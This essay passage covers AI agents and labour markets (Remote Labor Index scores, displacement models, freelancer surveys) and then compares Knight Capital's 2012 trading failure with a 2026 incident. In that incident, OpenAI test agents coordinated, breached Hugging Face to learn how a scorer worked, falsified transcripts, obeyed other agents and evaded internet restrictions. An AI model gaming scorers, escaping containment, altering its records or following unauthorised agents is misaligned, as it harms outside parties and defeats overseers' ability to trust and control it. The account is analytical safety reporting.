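One client wanted two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that included the supplied recipe photographs, the words "SPOOKTACULAR SALE", a 20 percent discount and a coupon code. An agent called Manus made them with an image generator, and the judges accepted the result. Each advertisement is a single picture, so anyone can easily see whether the code is there.

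Another client wanted an animated film about tree care, about 60 seconds long, with simple drawings, moving characters and a supplied voiceover. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed this project. An animator has to keep the drawings consistent and match them to the voice, then watch the film and correct what looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and repair their own work, especially work involving sound, moving images or interaction.

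The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best success rate had risen to 15.8 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 240 projects, that means 38 successes, up from 6. Fable 5 also attempted what appears to be the same tree-care film, and its animation was smoother than in earlier attempts but still not good enough for a client to accept.

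Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. At launch, one common set-up gave agents an hour by default, and none spent more than $30 on a project. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it found the result acceptable or the budget ran out. But the set-up doesn't explain all of the improvement, since Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar one, with a smaller budget for a cheaper model, and reached 8.3 percent.

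The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI system. The AI judge had matched human judges on older models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply both a 3D model and realistic pictures. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator with a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice its flaws, and AI judges are still poor at using the software needed to do that.

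### When it pays to try an agent

A client could give every project to an agent first and hire a person only if the agent failed. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on each attempt and succeeded 15.8 percent of the time, whatever the project's price, the client would spend $150 on a $200 project to save an average of about $32 in freelancers' fees. The client would save money overall only on projects priced above about $950, before counting the time spent checking the agent's work.

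Many attempts cost less than the maximum, and prices for a given level of ability may fall. A client may also be able to guess which projects an agent will complete. But the success rate may be lower on valuable projects. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects at launch, and those projects accounted for only 1.2 percent of the total value.

The Center found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music. A worker therefore cannot judge how safe a task is from automation by how long it takes.

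Even a score near 100 percent would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and collected the right files.

Epoch AI, the research institute where Brand and Burnham published their review, has tested agents on its own staff's work, which required the agents to find more of the context themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models scored 65 percent on average against the institute's marking scheme. The models could not necessarily do 65 percent of the jobs, because a report missing a third of its requirements is of limited use to an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models,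 including two newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Displacement and reinstatement

The argument about the calculator concerns what happens as the scores rise, so low scores today do not settle it. Economists usually approach that question with a model by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo. In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), they treat production as a range of tasks, some done by people and some by machines.

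In this model, automation displaces people from some tasks but also makes production cheaper, so the economy produces more and needs more of the work that people still do. This added demand may or may not make up for the lost tasks. New tasks then bring work back, an effect called reinstatement, provided that people do them better than machines.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and each receives an equal share of total spending, as in the simplest version of the model. New tasks replace old ones that machines had already taken over.

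| | Tasks for people | Tasks for machines | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Machines take over 10 tasks | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Then 10 new tasks arrive and people do them | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Or 10 new tasks arrive and machines do them | 50 | 50 | 50% |

In the second row, total pay falls unless the economy grows by at least 20 percent, because half of 120 equals 60 percent of 100. In the third row, workers recover their share.

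Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain why new tasks might keep appearing. Displacement makes labour cheaper, which gives firms less reason to automate further and more reason to invent work for people. But the two forces need not balance. In a later paper, they estimated that displacement and the creation of new tasks had roughly cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987. Over the next 30 years, before anyone sold AI agents, displacement was faster and the creation of new tasks slower.

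### If machines can do the new tasks too

The last row of the table gives the argument that this software breaks with earlier automation. Reinstatement works only if people keep an advantage in new tasks long enough to earn a living from them. If an agent can do a new task for a dollar an hour on the day it appears, no employer will pay a person much more than that to do it.

Mazeika and colleagues cite *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for the claim that AI could automate new jobs as they arise. The paper's model ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines take over steadily more complex ones. Wages can rise indefinitely if there are always more complex tasks that people can do and automation is slow enough, but they collapse if human ability has a ceiling and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before machines reach that ceiling,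 when automation frees workers faster than investment creates the equipment and businesses that would employ them.

Korinek and Suh therefore do not predict that work will end. Their result depends on whether human ability has a ceiling that machines can reach, and on how quickly machines approach it. Economic theory cannot answer either question, and the Remote Labor Index can only partly answer one, because it is a fixed set of past projects and can only show machines catching up with existing work. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to record when new kinds of work appear and how long people remain better at them.

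Unlike earlier workers or machines, agents both do tasks like a worker and can be bought in greater numbers like a machine. Edhan and Hellman (2026) call this artificial labour in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. A new occupation normally grows as people train for it, which may take years, but a firm with an agent that can do the work needs only more computing power.

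In their model, extra artificial labour reduces workers' total income if it is a close substitute for people and raises it if it is a poor one. They also treat a job as a set of tasks that needs a person as long as at least one task does. The number of jobs can then shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. If 100 people earn $50,000 each, and automation leaves 60 of them earning $60,000 each, average pay rises by a fifth but total pay falls by 28 percent.

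David Autor and Martha Gimbel are less ready to conclude that the pattern has broken. Autor's work on occupations that did not exist in 1940 shows how often earlier forecasters would have missed the jobs that came next, but he is unsure whether new work will arrive quickly enough this time. In 2025 Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale University, and her colleagues used employment records to measure how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared. They found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

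Neither argument shows that agents could not do the new jobs. Past reinstatement, in which new tasks for workers emerged alongside automation, is good evidence about machines that could each do only a few tasks. The mix of occupations has barely changed, which is good evidence that nothing drastic had happened by 2025. People who expect a break with earlier automation can accept both points, but they cannot cite the lack of a wave of new jobs as proof, because new occupations have usually taken decades to appear in the statistics.

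### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu co-wrote the model in which reinstatement can fail, but he expects AI to have a small effect over ten years. He calculated his 2024 estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, by multiplying three numbers.

Acemoglu's calculation starts with the share of tasks affected. About 20 percent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by pay, are exposed to AI, but he expected only about 23 percent of those to be worth automating within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The second number is the saving in labour costs on each task, about 27 percent, which he took from experiments with AI in writing and customer service. The third is labour's share of the cost of these tasks, about 54 percent.

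`0.046 × 0.27 × 0.54 ≈ 0.007`

The result is a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to between 1 and 1.6 percent. In October 2026, Acemoglu still expected "roughly 1.5%" over ten years, Business Today reported. He said most firms using AI were not yet seeing real gains, and that jobs requiring judgement and social skills would take longer to automate.

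The table keeps his method and changes the numbers. Only the first row is his estimate.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Saving on labour | Labour's share of cost | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 0.54 | 0.7% |
| AI does the affected tasks for nothing | 4.6% | 100% | 0.54 | 2.5% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 20% | 27% | 0.54 | 2.9% |
| Both of these | 20% | 100% | 0.54 | 10.8% |

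Labour's share of cost can't double, so agents would have to change the other two numbers to produce a revolution. A better agent that still did only 4.6 percent of tasks could not produce one, however cheap it was. The method also works better for small changes than for large ones, so the last row is only a rough guide.

More evidence supports a change in the saving than in the share of tasks. The 27 percent came from people working with AI, whereas an agent that completes a project alone can save much more. On a project at the index's average price, even an attempt costing $150 saves 76 percent if it succeeds. But most attempts fail, which keeps down the share of tasks worth automating. If the success rate continues to rise as it did between October 2025 and July 2026, Acemoglu's 23 percent will become hard to defend for remote work. Much of the economy is other work, such as construction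 and manufacturing, which he expects to take longer to automate because robots are limited and AI handles physical space poorly.

Acemoglu's estimate is also about output rather than jobs. A technology that does people's work only slightly more cheaply than they did can displace many of them while adding little to GDP. Acemoglu and Restrepo are especially worried about this kind of automation because it displaces workers while producing very little of the growth that would create demand for them elsewhere.

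### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study records from a large American payroll company. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and they do not claim that AI has reduced employment overall.

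The 19 percent is a gap between groups, so it could mean that exposed jobs for young people fell by 19 percent while other jobs did not change, or that exposed jobs did not change while the others grew by about 23 percent. In either case, young people would be finding fewer openings in fields such as programming and customer service than if those fields had kept pace with the rest of the market.

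Employers might be hiring fewer beginners because AI does the simple tasks that beginners used to do. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler point to remote work instead. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that AI can do are usually computer jobs, which people can also do from home. If beginners are harder to train remotely, firms that went remote would hire fewer of them even without AI.

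Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had considered remote work in their original 2025 paper. The decline was still present after they excluded occupations suited to it, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. A more direct test would compare firms in the same industry that adopted AI at different times but had similar rules about working from home.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, thinks the council shows why beginners are vulnerable. It had about 35 staff, and in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of its work. As a junior member in the 1990s, he analysed data and drafted memos and speeches, and he thinks AI could do 95 percent of that under the direction of senior colleagues. As chair, he spent most of his time briefing the president, testifying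 to Congress and talking to people.

Furman says the difference lies in the tasks, not in seniority or intelligence. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House body, are probably safer than some senior economists at his old one, because they run meetings and build coalitions. His estimate is one manager's judgement about work he knows well, and he admits that many former colleagues disliked it. The estimate also raises a problem that will be slow to appear in employment figures. The senior people who would direct the AI learned their trade by doing the work it would take over.

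### Displacement and new work among freelancers

Agents should affect freelancers early, since clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. In a September 2026 survey, PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* found that 45 percent of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier and 15 percent had less, but clients had asked 28.7 percent to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. A survey of working freelancers also tends to miss those who have quit freelancing.

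Clients had asked 36.6 percent of them to fix or finish something that AI had produced. This is reinstatement on a small scale, because the task barely existed five years ago and machines created it. The task may not stay with people, though. In the newer Remote Labor Index tests, a second agent already reviews the first one's work, and if such reviewers become good enough, machines will take over this task too. Researchers could test the argument for a break by tracking this task over the next few years.

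OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work. Larger budgets for some projects are also weak evidence of what happened to freelancers whose old projects disappeared.

Counts of job cuts are also hard to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that American companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. This is a small fraction of all layoffs, since American employers normally lay off well over a million people every month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may let jobs lapse because of AI without saying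 so.

The speed of change affects how well people can adjust. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found AI improving gradually across many kinds of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Gradual improvement gives workers some warning, but if AI is also improving at neighbouring tasks, people who move to them may gain only a few years, a problem the calculator did not cause.

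Economists increasingly consider a large disruption possible, but they do not claim that it has begun. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel prize winners, signed an open letter in July 2026. They warned that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years and listed large-scale job displacement among the risks.

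### If the past repeats itself

People who see AI agents as a continuation of earlier automation often mean this as reassurance. Furman questioned that reassurance years before AI agents, in a chapter called *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation in the Past?*, because the recent past had been bad for many workers. In the mid-1950s, about 98 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one. By 2016 the figure was about 88 percent. Automation was only one of several possible causes, but clearly not everyone who lost a job had found another.

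The real earnings of American men without a degree fell between 1979 and 2017, when computers still followed rules that people had written. Unemployment stayed fairly low for much of that time, partly because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. An economist who expects agents to repeat this experience is predicting serious harm, even if agents do not break with earlier automation.

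Furman's argument separates two questions that people in the dispute tend to merge. Forecasters need to know whether agents break with earlier automation, because the answer determines how far past data can guide them. But that answer does not determine whether workers will need help with income, retraining or finding new jobs.

### Taking away the learned component

Much future automation may not need AI. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to judge whether existing technology could feasibly take over a significant part of each of 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies. For each task, it also judged whether a learned model was central to the method, which in effect means that the task would not be automated without one.

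A payroll office that replaces paper forms with a fixed script would pass that test because the script contains nothing learned, but an office that uses a language model to interpret handwritten complaints would not. Learned models were central to about 35 percent of the tasks that could be automated in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. Ordinary rule-based software accounted for more than half of the tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in high-income ones.

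The share of tasks open to automation ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In every country, tasks where automation could only replace workers outnumbered those where it could only assist them, though in roughly half it could do either. The next wave of automation in much of the world may therefore resemble the one American clerks went through decades ago.

These are a language model's judgements about what is feasible, not records of what firms have done. Garg and colleagues checked them against real data and found that the judgements improved predictions of firms' technology use in 11 of 12 countries and of AI use in 19 of 23. This result supports the broad pattern more strongly than it supports the rating of any single task.

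The test also identifies learned systems rather than agents, since a workflow can depend on a learned component as much as an agent does. To find out what generated plans add, researchers would also need to compare the agent with a workflow in which the same model follows steps that people fixed in advance. If the workflow did the job nearly as well, the effect on employment would come mostly from what the model had learned, and little from letting it choose its own steps.

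## Two failures compared, Knight Capital in 2012 and Hugging Face in 2026

If generated plans make software harder to check, that should show in how it fails. In 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program followed its written instructions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used steps nobody had written to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

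### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the parent) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

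The fault was much older, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order settling the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the order was filled.

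Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Suppose a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time. Any of the seven updated servers would send five child orders and stop. On the eighth, the same flag would start Power Peg, which would keep buying 100 shares at a time. On 1 August, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

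Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the problem while SMARS kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too.

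People had written every instruction that SMARS carried out, but over many years, and nobody had considered how the old and new instructions would interact. Instructions written in advance can therefore surprise the people responsible for them, even when the machine executes each one correctly.

### OpenAI's agents under test

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which contains 898 tasks. Each requires an agent to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The company wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than the models it gives customers. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks turned out to be impossible.

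OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both of which study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and published their own findings on the same day as the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for help where other agents could find it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

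Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

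### What the agents were trying to achieve

These models write out reasoning before they act, and investigators infer an agent's aims from that text and from its messages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Within hours of the first messages, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and stopped, but some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Agents with impossible tasks therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer or change the record it would read. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

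OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, calling attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. But it reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, which fits the investigators' explanation better. The attack was pointless under either explanation, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag.

OpenAI wanted the model to show that it could exploit a particular weakness, so a flag obtained some other way would have met the agents' objective but not the specification. The invoice agent that approves everything at least satisfies the measure its company uses, whereas OpenAI's agents put great effort into satisfying a measure that OpenAI had not applied.

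The agents also took instructions from one another. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. In another case, an agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. It paused, but went ahead when a second agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO". Other agents declined to join, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

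Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. A transcript is useful for checking what an agent did only if the agent cannot alter it.

OpenAI set the dates the outside investigators could cover and was able to redact their report, though they say the report notes any important redaction. They did not examine what happened during training or how OpenAI had responded to earlier warnings. The evidence on both comes mainly from OpenAI.

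### Comparing the two failures

| | Knight Capital | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the steps | Programmers, years or days beforehand | The agents, as they ran |
| Warning signs | 97 emails before the market opened | Forbidden messages and internet access, seen in late May |
| Time from start to discovery or shutdown | About 45 minutes to shutdown | 11 days from the first July message to OpenAI's alert |
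| Could a review of the code have found the fault? | Yes, if it covered all eight servers | No, because no code contained the plan |
| Main repairs | Checks on new code, automatic trading limits, rules for emergencies | Isolation, monitoring, rules for emergencies, further training |

The two failures are most alike in their warning signs. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. More than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

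One of them led to a repair. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff blocked a route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, but those leading the response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating again by another route. If Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server, it could not have run again. OpenAI closed one route but did not change the impossible tasks or the agents' training, so the agents still had a reason to look for other routes.

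The older program, SMARS, was much faster. It made almost 1,500 trades a second, so Knight is a better illustration than Hugging Face of Wiener's warning that people may understand a fast machine too late. OpenAI had about three days between the first July message and the attack. It says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on these tests. The estimate is for the system as of late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

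A review of only Knight's new code would probably have found nothing, because that code worked. To find the fault, someone had to compare the eight servers or read the Power Peg code with the 2005 change in mind. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

Reviewers at OpenAI could have looked for conditions that made a harmful plan more likely, and might have found the impossible tasks. They could also have checked the training records for attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code, which OpenAI later found had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. But such a review would have shown only that something might go wrong, whereas checking Knight's eighth server would have revealed the fault itself.

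### How often agents exceed their instructions

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from tests, invented results and actions against users' wishes. The July attack was therefore not an isolated case. But the 44 cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.

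In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 14 percent. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

These conditions help show what an agent may do with few restrictions, but not how often it would do so for ordinary customers, whose tasks are different and whose agents usually run with the filters on. A filter that blocks hacking, for example, would also block some unsanctioned actions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

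Nobody has shown that the same reduction would apply to AISI's tests. If it did, about one run in 1,200 would still include an unsanctioned action. Customers may also give agents longer tasks and more access than testers do, and both could raise the rate.

Test conditions matter to outsiders too. Hugging Face did not take part in OpenAI's test, and the attack did real damage even though no customer was using the agents.

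### What OpenAI changed

Some of OpenAI's repairs resemble Knight's. In its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed code, whether its trading limits could stop orders automatically, and how staff responded to incidents. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

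For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been fast enough in July, when the attack developed over days, but far too slow for Knight, which lost an average of over $300 million per half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

Other changes have no counterpart at Knight. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to keep to their permissions on long tasks, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Its training now scores more of how an agent completed a task, as well as whether it did. Knight needed only to delete Power Peg, but engineers can't remove a habit from a trained model by deleting a few lines. They have to train the model again and then test whether the habit has gone.

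OpenAI also locked away the research model responsible for most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools.

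OpenAI restarted the large run two days later and began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in training got round its internet restrictions again. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing with tools for its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since moved on to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is one of the models Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work.

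### Distorted intelligence

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks people have misread incidents like this one. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he writes that he sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. He blames the incidents on how companies train their models. A company rewards one large model for its results in coding, then in legal work or mathematics, using narrow measures such as the share of tasks completed. Each round of training adjusts the whole model, so Acemoglu suspects that changes that raise its score in one field may distort its behaviour in others.

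Acemoglu compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes. He would use simpler measures, which are harder to game, and confine models to particular kinds of work. He admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure his explanation is right.

OpenAI's findings support much of the diagnosis, since training rewarded some of the probing that later appeared in the attack, but they offer less support for the remedies. The real scorer was already simpler than the one the agents were trying to fool, and that did not stop them. Confining the model to one field would not have helped much either, because the field was hacking, and a specialist model for computer security would need the same skills.

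Knight's router, SMARS, had no training that could distort its behavior and did only one kind of work, yet it lost the company $460 million. In both cases, limiting how far the software's actions could reach would have helped more than limiting the subjects it worked on. Knight needed a cap on how much SMARS could trade, and OpenAI needed test environments that its agents could not leave, which it thought it had.

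### Learning from use

The economist Joshua Gans answered Acemoglu on social media and collected their posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He argues that people always choose the objective in machine learning. Engineers decide what to reward, and the people who rate a model's answers build their own judgement into it. Gans also rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a system could be both. He cites Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an extremely capable machine whose goal of making paperclips leads it to harm everyone.

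Gans describes Acemoglu's proposal as "walls on use" and objects that it would suppress experimentation and leave discovery to a few people. He thinks most current uses of AI would never have appeared under such a policy. He would rather deal with the harms as they emerge, much as people have learned to live with one another's faults.

He is right that OpenAI chose the tasks and the score, but those choices did not determine everything the agents pursued. Some worked towards goals that other agents had given them, and many tried to satisfy a check that OpenAI had left out. Samuel would have called these aims subsidiary intentions, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen them.

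Learning from experience also depends on drawing a wide enough lesson. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery, then mistakenly used the test data for live trading on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system concerned but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". SMARS failed less than ten months after the October loss. OpenAI's repair in early July was similarly narrow, and the larger failure followed within a week.

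Gans could reply that restrictions on use would mainly affect the public's use of AI, which caused neither failure. That is a fair defence of letting people experiment with chatbots, but a weaker defence of experiments that harm a company that never agreed to take part. Hugging Face could not learn from OpenAI's warning signs in May, because only OpenAI had seen them.

### Ordinary safety engineering

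In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet. They accept that such technologies can transform society but reject treating AI as a separate species. They argue that established safety methods also apply to AI. These include circuit breakers, which stop a system when it passes a set threshold, and the rule that a program should have only the access it needs.

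A circuit breaker tied to the account's $2 million limit could have prevented nearly all of Knight's loss, because at the average rate on 1 August, SMARS would have passed that limit in about a second.

Much of the OpenAI case fits as well. The company did not switch on monitors it already had, and a warning did not reach the right people. Safety engineers in any industry would recognise both mistakes. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, also saw continuity. In July, before the detailed reports came out, he said in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that language models were getting better at finding security weaknesses, which helps defenders as well as attackers. He thought OpenAI was stressing the danger to advertise the power of its technology. OpenAI may well gain from looking powerful, but that motive does not explain what outside investigators found in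 the agents' messages.

The failure to isolate the agents is harder to compare with earlier automation failures. OpenAI had tested the barriers, but the agents searched for a way past them and found weaknesses that nobody had known about, which a worn brake or other failing part does not do. Security engineers already plan for intruders who search for weaknesses, so their methods still apply, but a company has to use them against its own software and cannot assume that software's records are accurate. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls will not be enough on their own as agents become more capable.

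### Risk from pursuing a goal

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, believes that goal-seeking agents bring a new kind of risk. Having more resources and avoiding interference help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may pursue both without being told to. In 2025 he proposed building AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. People could also use it to check what agents were about to do.

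Parts of the July record look like what he fears. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others researched how to alter or delete their transcripts. No earlier case in this history includes anything similar.

The record also shows that the agents obstructed one another's work, that some refused on ethical grounds, and that hundreds spent days on a check that did not exist. They were far from a single determined adversary, but one of the outside investigators still wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

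Bengio can accept that software without goals can be dangerous, so Knight's failure is not evidence against his view. But his proposal would not prevent every such failure, because a system that only predicts could still cause a disaster if somebody connected its output to a stock exchange without a limit.

Future incidents could help decide between Bengio's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor. If ordinary engineering is enough, agents should break out less often once companies monitor and isolate all their tests. If goal-seeking is the deeper problem, more capable agents should keep finding new ways out despite better controls. The incident on 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI announced its changes, supports Bengio's view, but only weakly, because OpenAI was still introducing several of the controls and this time stopped the affected run.

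### Who answers for an agent

The SEC examined what Knight had failed to check and did not blame the loss on SMARS. The rule it applied required the chief executive to personally certify the firm's controls every year. In his certificate for 2012, he stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and the SEC did not accept this as a statement that the controls complied.

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigators should treat OpenAI in a similar way. They say phrases such as "rogue agent" draw attention to the model and away from the people who designed its environment, which helps the company build its defence. In early November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

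Nguyen and colleagues' point holds whichever explanation of the agents' behaviour is right. People at OpenAI decided to run the tests without the monitors, and to resume the tests after the repair in early July, though nobody there chose to attack Hugging Face.

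## AI laboratories that automate their own research

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models, so better software can speed up the work of improving it further. Earlier machines such as the Jacquard loom did not help anyone design their successors. If this feedback is strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more computers. Like agents that process invoices, agents that improve AI change who does the work, but they could also change how fast the economy grows.

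People call this process recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about what counts. As METR notes, some apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the loosest definitions could cover almost any technology. For example, engineers have long used lathes to make parts for better lathes. The effect on growth depends on how strong the feedback is.

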